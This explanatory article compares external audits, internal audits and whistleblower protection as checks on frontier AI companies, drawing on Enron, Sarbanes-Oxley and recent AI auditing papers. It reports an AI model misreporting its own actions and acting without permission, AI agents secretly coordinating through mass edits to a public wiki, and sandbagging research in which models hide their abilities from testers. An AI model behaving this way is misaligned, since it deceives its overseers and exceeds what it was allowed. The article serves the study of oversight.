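# External audits, internal audits and protected whistleblowing as checks on AI companies

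## What are external audit, internal audit and protected whistleblowing?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish their own accounts of how safe those models are. External audit, internal audit and protected whistleblowing are three ways for someone else to check those accounts. In an external audit, a qualified outside body examines the company's systems, records and claims and reaches a stated conclusion. In an internal audit, a unit inside the company checks the controls on risk and reports to the board of directors. This unit is separate from the people who build and manage the company's products. In protected whistleblowing, an employee reports wrongdoing or danger, and the law shields them from punishment for reporting it. All three are older than the AI industry, and most of what people know about them comes from finance.

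The companies covered here are frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Outsiders cannot read all the evidence about the safety of these models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave two reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Members of the public who read a developer's risk report (its written argument about how dangerous its models are and why it accepts the risk) must therefore take much of it on trust.

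### One question and three ways to answer it

Suppose a developer reports that it tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the result was reassuring. Did it run that test, on that model, in the way it describes?

An outside auditor starts with no knowledge and has to ask the company for material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of material an auditor might request. (The paper has more than forty authors, several of them employed by organisations that examine AI companies.) For the biology test, the useful items would be the prompts, the scoring rules and the logs of what the model wrote. The history of the model's saved versions would show whether the company tested the version it released, and computing records would show whether the declared runs match the logged ones. The auditor could also interview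 the staff who did the work, or repeat the test on a copy of the model with few safeguards, since refusals hide how much the model knows. But an auditor can check every log the company hands over and still not know about a run the company left out, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

An internal auditor already has access to the company's offices and systems. They would probably find the company's own rule on what must happen before a release, then check the approvals and decision logs for this one to see whether staff followed it, and who waived it if anyone did. They probably wouldn't repeat the biology test. The auditor then reports to the board, and the public usually doesn't see the findings.

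An employee who ran a test, or whose manager cancelled it, doesn't need to request information about it. They may also know things nobody wrote down, such as that a deadline cut the testing from two weeks to three days. But one employee sees only part of a company and may misinterpret what they see. Nobody has commissioned their report, and the employer can end their career at the company.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

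People in the field use "verification", "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect how far a finding can be relied on. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Assessment is their general word for verification, evaluation or both, however informal. They use "audit" more narrowly, for a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

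In the biology example, checking whether the test took place is verification, and assessing how much help the model gives is evaluation. A developer that honestly reports a poor test can do well on verification but badly on evaluation. Verification is also of little use when the claim is trivial. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment, and they argue that auditors should therefore also judge companies against outside standards, including informal best practice.

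An audit adds assurance, which is a conclusion that people who never saw the evidence can rely on. How far they can rely on it depends on the auditor's access and methods, and the same paper proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to express this. Even a good audit provides less assurance than many people suppose. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the more limited job the auditor has taken on.

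American law on company accounts uses the word "audit" more strictly. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* defines an audit as an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's financial statements, under set rules, to give an opinion on them. The firm must then either state its opinion or declare that it cannot form one. AI has no settled equivalent of those rules, so most of the outside bodies that now examine AI companies are better described as evaluators. The word "auditor" is best kept for a body that judges a company against a standard and gives assurance.

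Developers use their own terms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, refers to "third party assessments", which *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. That definition does not obviously cover how the company itself operates, such as who can overrule the safety staff or how it uses a model internally before release.

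One engagement can combine these activities. When the non-profit evaluator METR examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw written reasoning, and it answered a questionnaire, according to METR (2026). Running software tasks on the model was evaluation. The questionnaire answers were claims, and METR would have needed other evidence to verify them.

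### The three lines of control inside a company

Internal audit is the third of the "three lines of defence" in the standard account of how companies control risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, adopted this model in 2013. CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance* lists the lines as operational management, the risk management and compliance functions, and internal audit. The first line owns the risks and manages them day to day, as Zack explains in *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*. The second sets limits and monitors whether the first keeps to them. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board rather than to the executives who run them.

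At a frontier developer, the first line would be the researchers and engineers who train and release models. The second would be the staff who write the safety policy, set the danger thresholds and review each release against them. The third would be the internal auditors, who examine whether that review works. An external auditor is outside all three lines, and a whistleblower can come from any of them.

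The Institute revised the model in *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020), dropping "of defence" from the name and describing roles more than departments. The Chartered IIA notes in *Explained* that some organisations may blend the first two lines, a practical concession to small firms. AI companies may also be tempted to blend them, because the people who best understand a dangerous-capability test are often the people who built it.

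The third line does not have this flexibility. The Chartered IIA says in *New lines* that nobody can be independent of management and also take on management's responsibilities. Internal auditors may give advice as long as they remain free from management's interference and accountable to the governing body. If they take on a first- or second-line role, someone else must provide independent assurance for that activity. A safety team that designs the tests, runs them and approves the release is therefore not an internal audit function, even if its members are candid.

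### The organisations, and who controls what they publish

Among AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI have the fullest public records of dealings with outside evaluators. METR assesses frontier models and, increasingly, the developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive and otherwise misaligned behaviour. It reported taking steps towards working inside companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes outside auditing of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluation organisations.

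An embedded evaluator is an outside body whose staff work within the company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

An auditor with access to evidence may not be free to publish its findings. METR's terms differed across three engagements in 2026. In one, on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. In another, a lighter review of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted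 nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a deeper study of another part of the same document, describes better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. A reader of that review at least knows where the gaps are. A veto is worse for the reader than any redaction, because a review that a company suppresses may leave no public trace.

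The table below compares the three channels. For external audit it describes AI practice as of late 2026, with finance as the contrast.

| | External audit | Internal audit | Protected whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The AI company. In US public companies, a committee of independent directors chooses the financial auditor. | The company, ideally with the board deciding on the head of the unit. | Nobody. The employee decides to report. |
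| Who pays? | Usually the company under audit (the auditee-pays model), though some evaluators rely on other funding. | The company. | Nobody pays for the report; the company pays the reporter's salary and may try to stop. |
| What can the checker see? | What the company agrees to show, from the public product up to model internals, logs and staff interviews. | In principle, any record or unit in the company. | Whatever the job brings into view, including unwritten decisions. |
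| To whom does the checker report? | The company and its board, sometimes a regulator, and often the public. | The board or its audit committee. | A manager, the board, a government agency or a legislator. |
| What may the checker publish? | What the contract permits. METR's terms in 2026 ran from a company veto to limited redaction. | Normally nothing. | The company has no editing rights, but secrecy agreements may bind the employee, and legal protection may not extend to public statements. |
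| What protects the checker? | The contract and the checker's reputation. Financial auditors also have independence rules and an official overseer. | A reporting line to the board that executives cannot cut. | Laws against retaliation, where they apply. |

Outside evaluators of AI companies have little protection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That seems right as a description of the legal position, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor. But the access may still be useful, because an evaluator whom a company expels can usually tell the public that it has left.

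### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

People tend to treat the three channels together largely because of the Enron scandal. Enron, once the world's largest energy trader, used off-books partnerships to hide billions of dollars in losses and debt (Treasury & Risk, 2014). According to Brickey's *From Enron to WorldCom and Beyond*, the company announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity on 16 October 2001. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, opened an inquiry the next day. Enron told its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about the inquiry on 19 October, and on 23 October Andersen's Enron team began destroying Enron documents wholesale.

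Enron was the largest single account of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, according to K&L Gates' *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP*. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. Enron's own staff did not make up for the auditor's failure. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg later wrote of a "corporate code of silence" that discouraged employees from reporting the fraud to the authorities or within the company, as FindLaw notes in *Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Protection Extended by Supreme Court*.

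The American audit profession regulated itself until July 2002, when Congress changed the rules for external audit, internal audit and protected whistleblowing in a single statute. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* traces a run of failures under self-regulation back to the 1965 collapse of Westec, an oil and mining company.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation and not a government agency, to oversee outside auditors. The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects them and disciplines them. Exactly two of its five members must be or have been certified accountants. Congress also took the hiring of the auditor away from management. A committee of independent directors now appoints the auditor, sets the fee, which the company still pays, and settles disputes between the auditor and the executives.

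Executives must report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, and under the original Act the outside auditor had to attest to that report. The same committee of directors must also have a procedure for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee therefore receives both the outside auditor's findings and the employees' complaints, and can compare them.

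Congress protected whistleblowers by barring public companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or harassing an employee who reports suspected fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or a supervisor or company investigator. An employee who wins a case gets their job back, lost pay with interest, and legal costs. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection also covers employees of a public company's private contractors, such as the staff of an outside accounting firm (SCOTUSblog).

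AI policy writers often borrow from this statute. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also treat whistleblower protection as a complement to auditing, reasoning that a company is less likely to mislead when its staff can safely contradict it. The statute's whistleblower clause is harder to apply to AI. Congress wrote it for fraud and breaches of securities rules, so it does not cover an employee who reports only that a model is dangerous, with no deception of investors or anyone else.

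## What can a company's own auditors find, and where do they stop?

An internal auditor can examine an AI model during development, before anyone outside the company knows it exists. This early access is perhaps the best argument for internal audit, because a company cannot undo some releases. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a developer can never take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after publishing them.

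*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) reported that outside auditors mostly examined systems after launch, when people had already been harmed, and could often only send inputs and study the outputs. Some outside evaluators now get far better access, but a company's own auditors still have an advantage. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), they work inside the company's security systems and can inspect the most sensitive material without anyone sending it elsewhere. They also stay long enough to check whether promised fixes were made.

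Internal auditors can give evidence to the executives who decide on a release, or to the directors who can overrule those executives, before anyone outside the company is harmed. They don't normally have a veto over releases themselves, though Raji and colleagues list abandoning the product as one possible result of an audit.

### How an internal audit of an AI product works

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed their procedure from aerospace, medical devices and finance. They illustrated it with two products from an invented consultancy: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens for child abuse. The consultancy's auditors judge both products against its five declared principles, which include privacy and non-discrimination.

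The audit begins with scoping, when the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors then work out who might be affected and write a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the intended use. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review, since developers may not notice their own assumptions.

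In the mapping stage, the auditors draw up a stakeholder map of who built what, so that someone can later trace a decision to a person. They also interview the engineers and write up the interviews as a field study. The interviews matter because choices that each seemed sensible to the person who made them can add up to an unsafe system. The auditors also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering exercise that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. A false alarm from the screening tool could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The smile detector might exclude autistic people, or people from cultures with different customs about smiling in photographs.

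The auditors next collect artifacts: they gather the engineers' records and use a design checklist to find the gaps. They look especially for a datasheet, which describes how the team collected its data, and a model card, which states the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it.

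The auditors start testing in earnest only after this work. They use their list of failures to choose inputs that they expect to break the system, and they record what happens. They use the results to make a risk chart that ranks each danger by its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the declared principles and agree on a mitigation plan with the engineers. They also compile a summary report and a design history file that lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions. The photo booth might go ahead once the engineers have retrained the model on more varied faces and switched the automatic trigger off by default. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool.

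Since both products are imaginary, the paper cannot show that such auditors catch what engineers miss. It also leaves open how large a gap in the smile detector's performance between groups should cause it to fail. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask for a threshold and acknowledge that nobody has set one. The auditors also use the company's own principles as their standard, so a company with undemanding principles can pass easily.

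### Schuett's argument for an auditor who reports to the board

Raji and colleagues say the auditors can be any dedicated team of employees. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wants them to be the third line of the three lines model, a team with its own head and direct access to the board.

He argues that non-executive directors know little about risk because they work part-time and learn about it mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer, for example by pointing out that the method behind them was flawed.

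At a frontier developer, the auditors would have plenty to question in the tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett gives four reasons why those tests may mislead:

- Staff may never have tested for a particular capability.
- A model's behaviour in the laboratory may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.
- The people who run the tests have often built the model, and want to release it.
- A model capable of deceiving its testers could hide what it can do.

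Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond. When he wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included a promise to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause is very expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude the safeguards are good enough.

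Schuett also proposes that internal audit receive reports from whistleblowers, though he admits this is not a typical part of its job. In his example, an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An internal auditor could report the concern to the board without sensitive information leaving the company.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging, but the association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. None of his evidence comes from an AI developer with an internal audit unit, because he could not find one.

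He concedes that auditors slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks an audit might have added weeks or months, though he considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the developer. He also concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and that the unit's value depends on its staff, while few people know both AI and auditing. He therefore wants outside auditors as well, and expects that governments will eventually need to regulate, since companies should not "grade their own homework".

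Gomez and colleagues examined what the unit would do day to day, which Schuett had left open. Auditors who examine the model itself get the most direct evidence of danger, but their findings go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around the safeguards. If they examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, the findings last longer but don't show how dangerous the model is. Checking how the company makes decisions is cheapest but can mislead. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures, yet left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Gomez and colleagues conclude that auditors need to work at all three levels, under a permanent head of audit who can call in outside specialists.

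### What developers have in place

Most developers do not publicly promise anything like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit. Scores varied much more for "speak-up culture", which covers channels for staff to report concerns and protection for those who use them. The table shows five of the companies, including G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates.

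| Company | Internal audit | Speak-up culture | Internal check described in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | General corporate governance, including internal audit |
| Anthropic | 25% | 90% | A Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | A governance board of senior managers, and internal compliance audits |
| xAI | 10% | 75% | Regular reviews of its own compliance |
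| OpenAI | 0% | 25% | A Safety Advisory Group, and a safety committee of the board |

Stelling and colleagues read only published documents, so a company that scores zero has made no public commitment but may still have auditors. Microsoft's 50 per cent is also uncertain, because its auditors may check only that staff followed procedure. Still, Anthropic, G42 and xAI score far higher for inviting staff to report problems than for having an independent unit that could investigate them. Companies could probably close this gap with existing practices. Internal audit has a long history in banking and other industries, and a company that copied the best governance commitment on each point from the other eleven companies would score 75 per cent for governance, against a median of 20.

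Safety committees provide some of the oversight that internal auditors don't. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. The board's safety committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. But directors who depend on management's reports still have the problem that Schuett describes.

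At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after reading internal reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. Staff can also report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised that complaints about the officer's conduct could go to the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is there to make decisions or to challenge them, and an internal auditor could not do both.

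Anthropic also has a team whose explicit task, according to Schuett, is to show how the company's methods for aligning its models could fail. It is a research team, but its work is close in spirit to an audit. When Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it paired its own analysis with an outside review by METR. Gomez and colleagues see this pairing as an answer to the suspicion that a company is judging its own work. However, the review was limited because METR relied mainly on the company's answers about a list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

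The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works, and to ensure that the results reach the board. It lets each company decide who does the checking.

Companies can also rewrite the policies that internal auditors would check them against. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. An auditor checking compliance after August would have found less to object to, though the company was no safer.

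### GPT-6.1 Astra and the German wiki

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing, Zeff reported in the *Wall Street Journal* (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

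This is good evidence that a developer's staff can find a serious fault before release and that the company will sometimes cancel a product because of it. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it. But researchers and safety staff, who belong to the first and second lines, found the fault, so the case supports internal testing more than internal audit. Zeff calls such a cancellation rare, which could mean that most models are good enough or that most worried researchers are overruled. Outsiders can't tell which, because a company has little reason to announce when it overrules its testers.

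Disclosure was also fairly painless here. No customer had used the model, and the announcement made OpenAI look careful.

In another case, outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had made to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The agents appear to have coordinated with each other there in May and June 2026. After the researchers published their findings, OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*.

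It is less clear how long OpenAI had known. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, Nolan (2026) described weeks of silence from the company. A month later, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), she wrote that it had reportedly known for months. But Stanciuc writes that the edits went undetected until late August. Either OpenAI's staff found the problem early and the company kept it quiet, or its monitoring missed thousands of edits on a public website until then.

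Internal auditors could have helped in either case, by testing the monitoring or by asking who had decided against telling anyone. But they would have reported their findings to the board, and the public might still not have known. Nolan reports that OpenAI has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents, and that it has alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. A written standard would at least give internal auditors something specific to check, such as whether staff told the affected organisation within a set number of days.

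### Pressure on auditors who work for the company

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salary and their next job there. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. This can happen without threats, since it may be enough for auditors to know which findings would be unwelcome.

Deadlines further limit what internal auditors can find. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, while large AI models come out roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid, narrow review takes six to eight weeks. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. An eight-week review that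 began when GPT-6 Astra came out would have finished around the end of October. Schuett expects developers to pressure auditors to hurry.

Groupthink is harder to observe. Because so few people understand both AI and auditing, a developer will be tempted to recruit auditors from its own safety teams, and they will bring the teams' assumptions with them. Some of those assumptions seem to be common across the industry. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies, and nine scored zero on commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. An auditor who only checks compliance with a framework will not notice a danger that the framework leaves out.

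Defenders of internal audit can reasonably reply that an annoyed executive cannot easily punish the head of audit if the board appoints them, decides their pay and protects the unit's budget. A board-approved plan also makes it harder to cut an audit short for a launch. Gomez and colleagues would also keep auditors' incentives separate from releases, and make staff who move over from a safety team wait before they audit controls they helped design. Outside specialists can join the most important reviews, which should reduce groupthink.

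These measures would probably help a lot, but they make the auditor depend on the board, and boards can be weak. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them. After protests inside and outside the company, directors who had voted for the dismissal had to resign. Schuett uses the episode to show why boards need better information, but it also suggests that information is of limited use if directors cannot enforce their decisions.

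A reporting line to the board also does not oblige anyone to inform the public. Directors may decide that silence is better for the company, and an auditor who has told them has done the job. The auditor does leave records, which Raji and colleagues hoped third parties would use for their own audits. An outside auditor with the design history file could reconstruct decisions that the company made in private, but the company would first have to hand over the file.

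## Why bring in outside auditors, and what would they examine?

The first reason for external audits is that a dangerous model could hurt many people who have no connection with the company, including some who have never used AI. These people may never learn what the company's own auditors find, because those auditors report to the board, which may keep the findings to itself.

People outside an AI company need to know how dangerous its model is, but the company cannot publish all its evidence, because some of it is dangerous to release or commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues think developers could publish more than they do, though much of the evidence would make little sense to non-experts.

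The company therefore interprets the evidence on everyone's behalf, and because it wants to release the product, it has a reason to interpret that evidence favourably. Brundage and colleagues point to Boeing, which itself certified 96 per cent of the parts in its 737 MAX airliner, under powers that the American aviation regulator had delegated. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

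The remaining option is for an independent expert to examine the confidential evidence and tell outsiders what they conclude, as financial auditors do with company accounts. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, prefers a comparison with consumer products. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that independent laboratories test the batteries in vacuum cleaners so that buyers don't have to, whereas AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

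This argument shows that someone outside the company should examine its work, but not that a private firm should do it. British and American government institutes already test some models before release, and have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want a single institution to control all AI oversight. Their choice creates new problems, since someone must license and pay the auditors.

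Outside auditors could also help honest companies. An auditor who has examined several developers may notice that one lacks a safeguard the others use. A bank or hospital could rely on a shared audit instead of investigating the model itself. However, careful developers would pay to be audited while careless ones could make the same claims without an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part.

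### The whole company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** criminals or governments use a model for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour:** a system does serious harm that nobody asked for, for example by deleting critical files.
- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with the model, or takes users' data.
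- **Emergent social phenomena:** people come to harm through their relationship with a system, for example through emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the list covered every case in which a general-purpose model did very significant harm. This is a fairly weak check, because a database of past incidents cannot include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. The list also leaves out slow changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

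For each category, the auditor would examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing they examined but wrong about the company. A developer runs many models, so an auditor might approve the public chatbot while engineers use an internal version with much wider permissions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a simple chat may still cause harm once other software lets it carry out long chains of actions. A company may protect its public product well but leave the servers that store the model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the product's safeguards.

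An auditor needs to examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of chip use might reveal a large training run that the company didn't disclose. Interviews might show that the staff who wrote a reassuring document were under pressure to finish it.

By September 2026 there was another reason to look inside companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use the models internally. It recommends that evaluators start by examining how a company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned with human intentions.

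### Conclusions that expire

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if the company relaxes a filter, connects the model to a new tool, or rewrites the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. An accurate audit report could therefore become misleading within weeks.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to list the conditions on which its conclusion depends, such as the version of the model and its safety settings. If a condition changes in a way that matters, the conclusion would lapse or carry a warning until the auditor has reviewed it. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the model's everyday behaviour continuously.

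European aviation already works partly like this, since an organisation that no longer meets the terms of its approval must apply to amend that approval. But aircraft change more slowly than AI products, and nobody has agreed how large a change to a model should cancel an audit. If the rule is too strict, audits will lapse every few days and people will ignore the warnings.

### Why testing through the public interface is too weak

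What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what the company lets them see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four main kinds of access:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send the model inputs and study its outputs.
- **Grey-box access:** the auditor can also see part of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
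- **White-box access:** the auditor can see everything inside the model, including its weights and the values it computes while it works, and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor gets information about the model, such as its code, its training data and the results of the company's own tests.

A paper by Casper and colleagues became a standard source for the argument that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send a model inputs and see its outputs. When the paper was written, that was mostly all that auditors of leading commercial models had. A model can receive so many possible inputs that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction, so black-box tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out. When a request is refused, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused it. A developer that knows the test questions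 can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, they can compare the answers it gives to people who say they are conservative with those it gives to people who say they are liberal. Matching answers wouldn't rule out pandering, because the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. With white-box access, they can check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way, though Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for such checks are imperfect.

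An auditor who can train the model further can also look for abilities that the developer tried to remove. Researchers have found that a small number of new training examples can undo much of a model's safety training. This matters even if the company never publishes the weights, because someone might steal them.

Later evidence supports the criticism of black-box testing but is less encouraging about the alternatives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some of a group of models to hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and another team tried to identify them. Methods that relied on outputs failed when a model had learned to imitate a weaker one. Examining the models' internal activity was more informative but also produced false alarms.

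Further training on just one correct answer brought back the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. The experiment may have been harder than real audits, because one team had deliberately built models to fool the other. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

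*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit. An auditor can use it on any kind of model, it carries less risk than deeper access, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is less certain, since a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Auditors also need enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get only days for work that needs weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. Without time to rerun and correct their tests, evaluators can miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

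The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and a little information may be enough for a minor update, while a much more capable model may need white-box access and full information. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

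### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" could describe three weeks of black-box testing or several years of auditing inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

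| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When feasible | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
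| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Well-studied cryptography is sound, and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

The forecasts for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

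Suppose a developer claims that it released the same model it tested, and that this model scored below the developer's danger threshold. An auditor has to check both claims.

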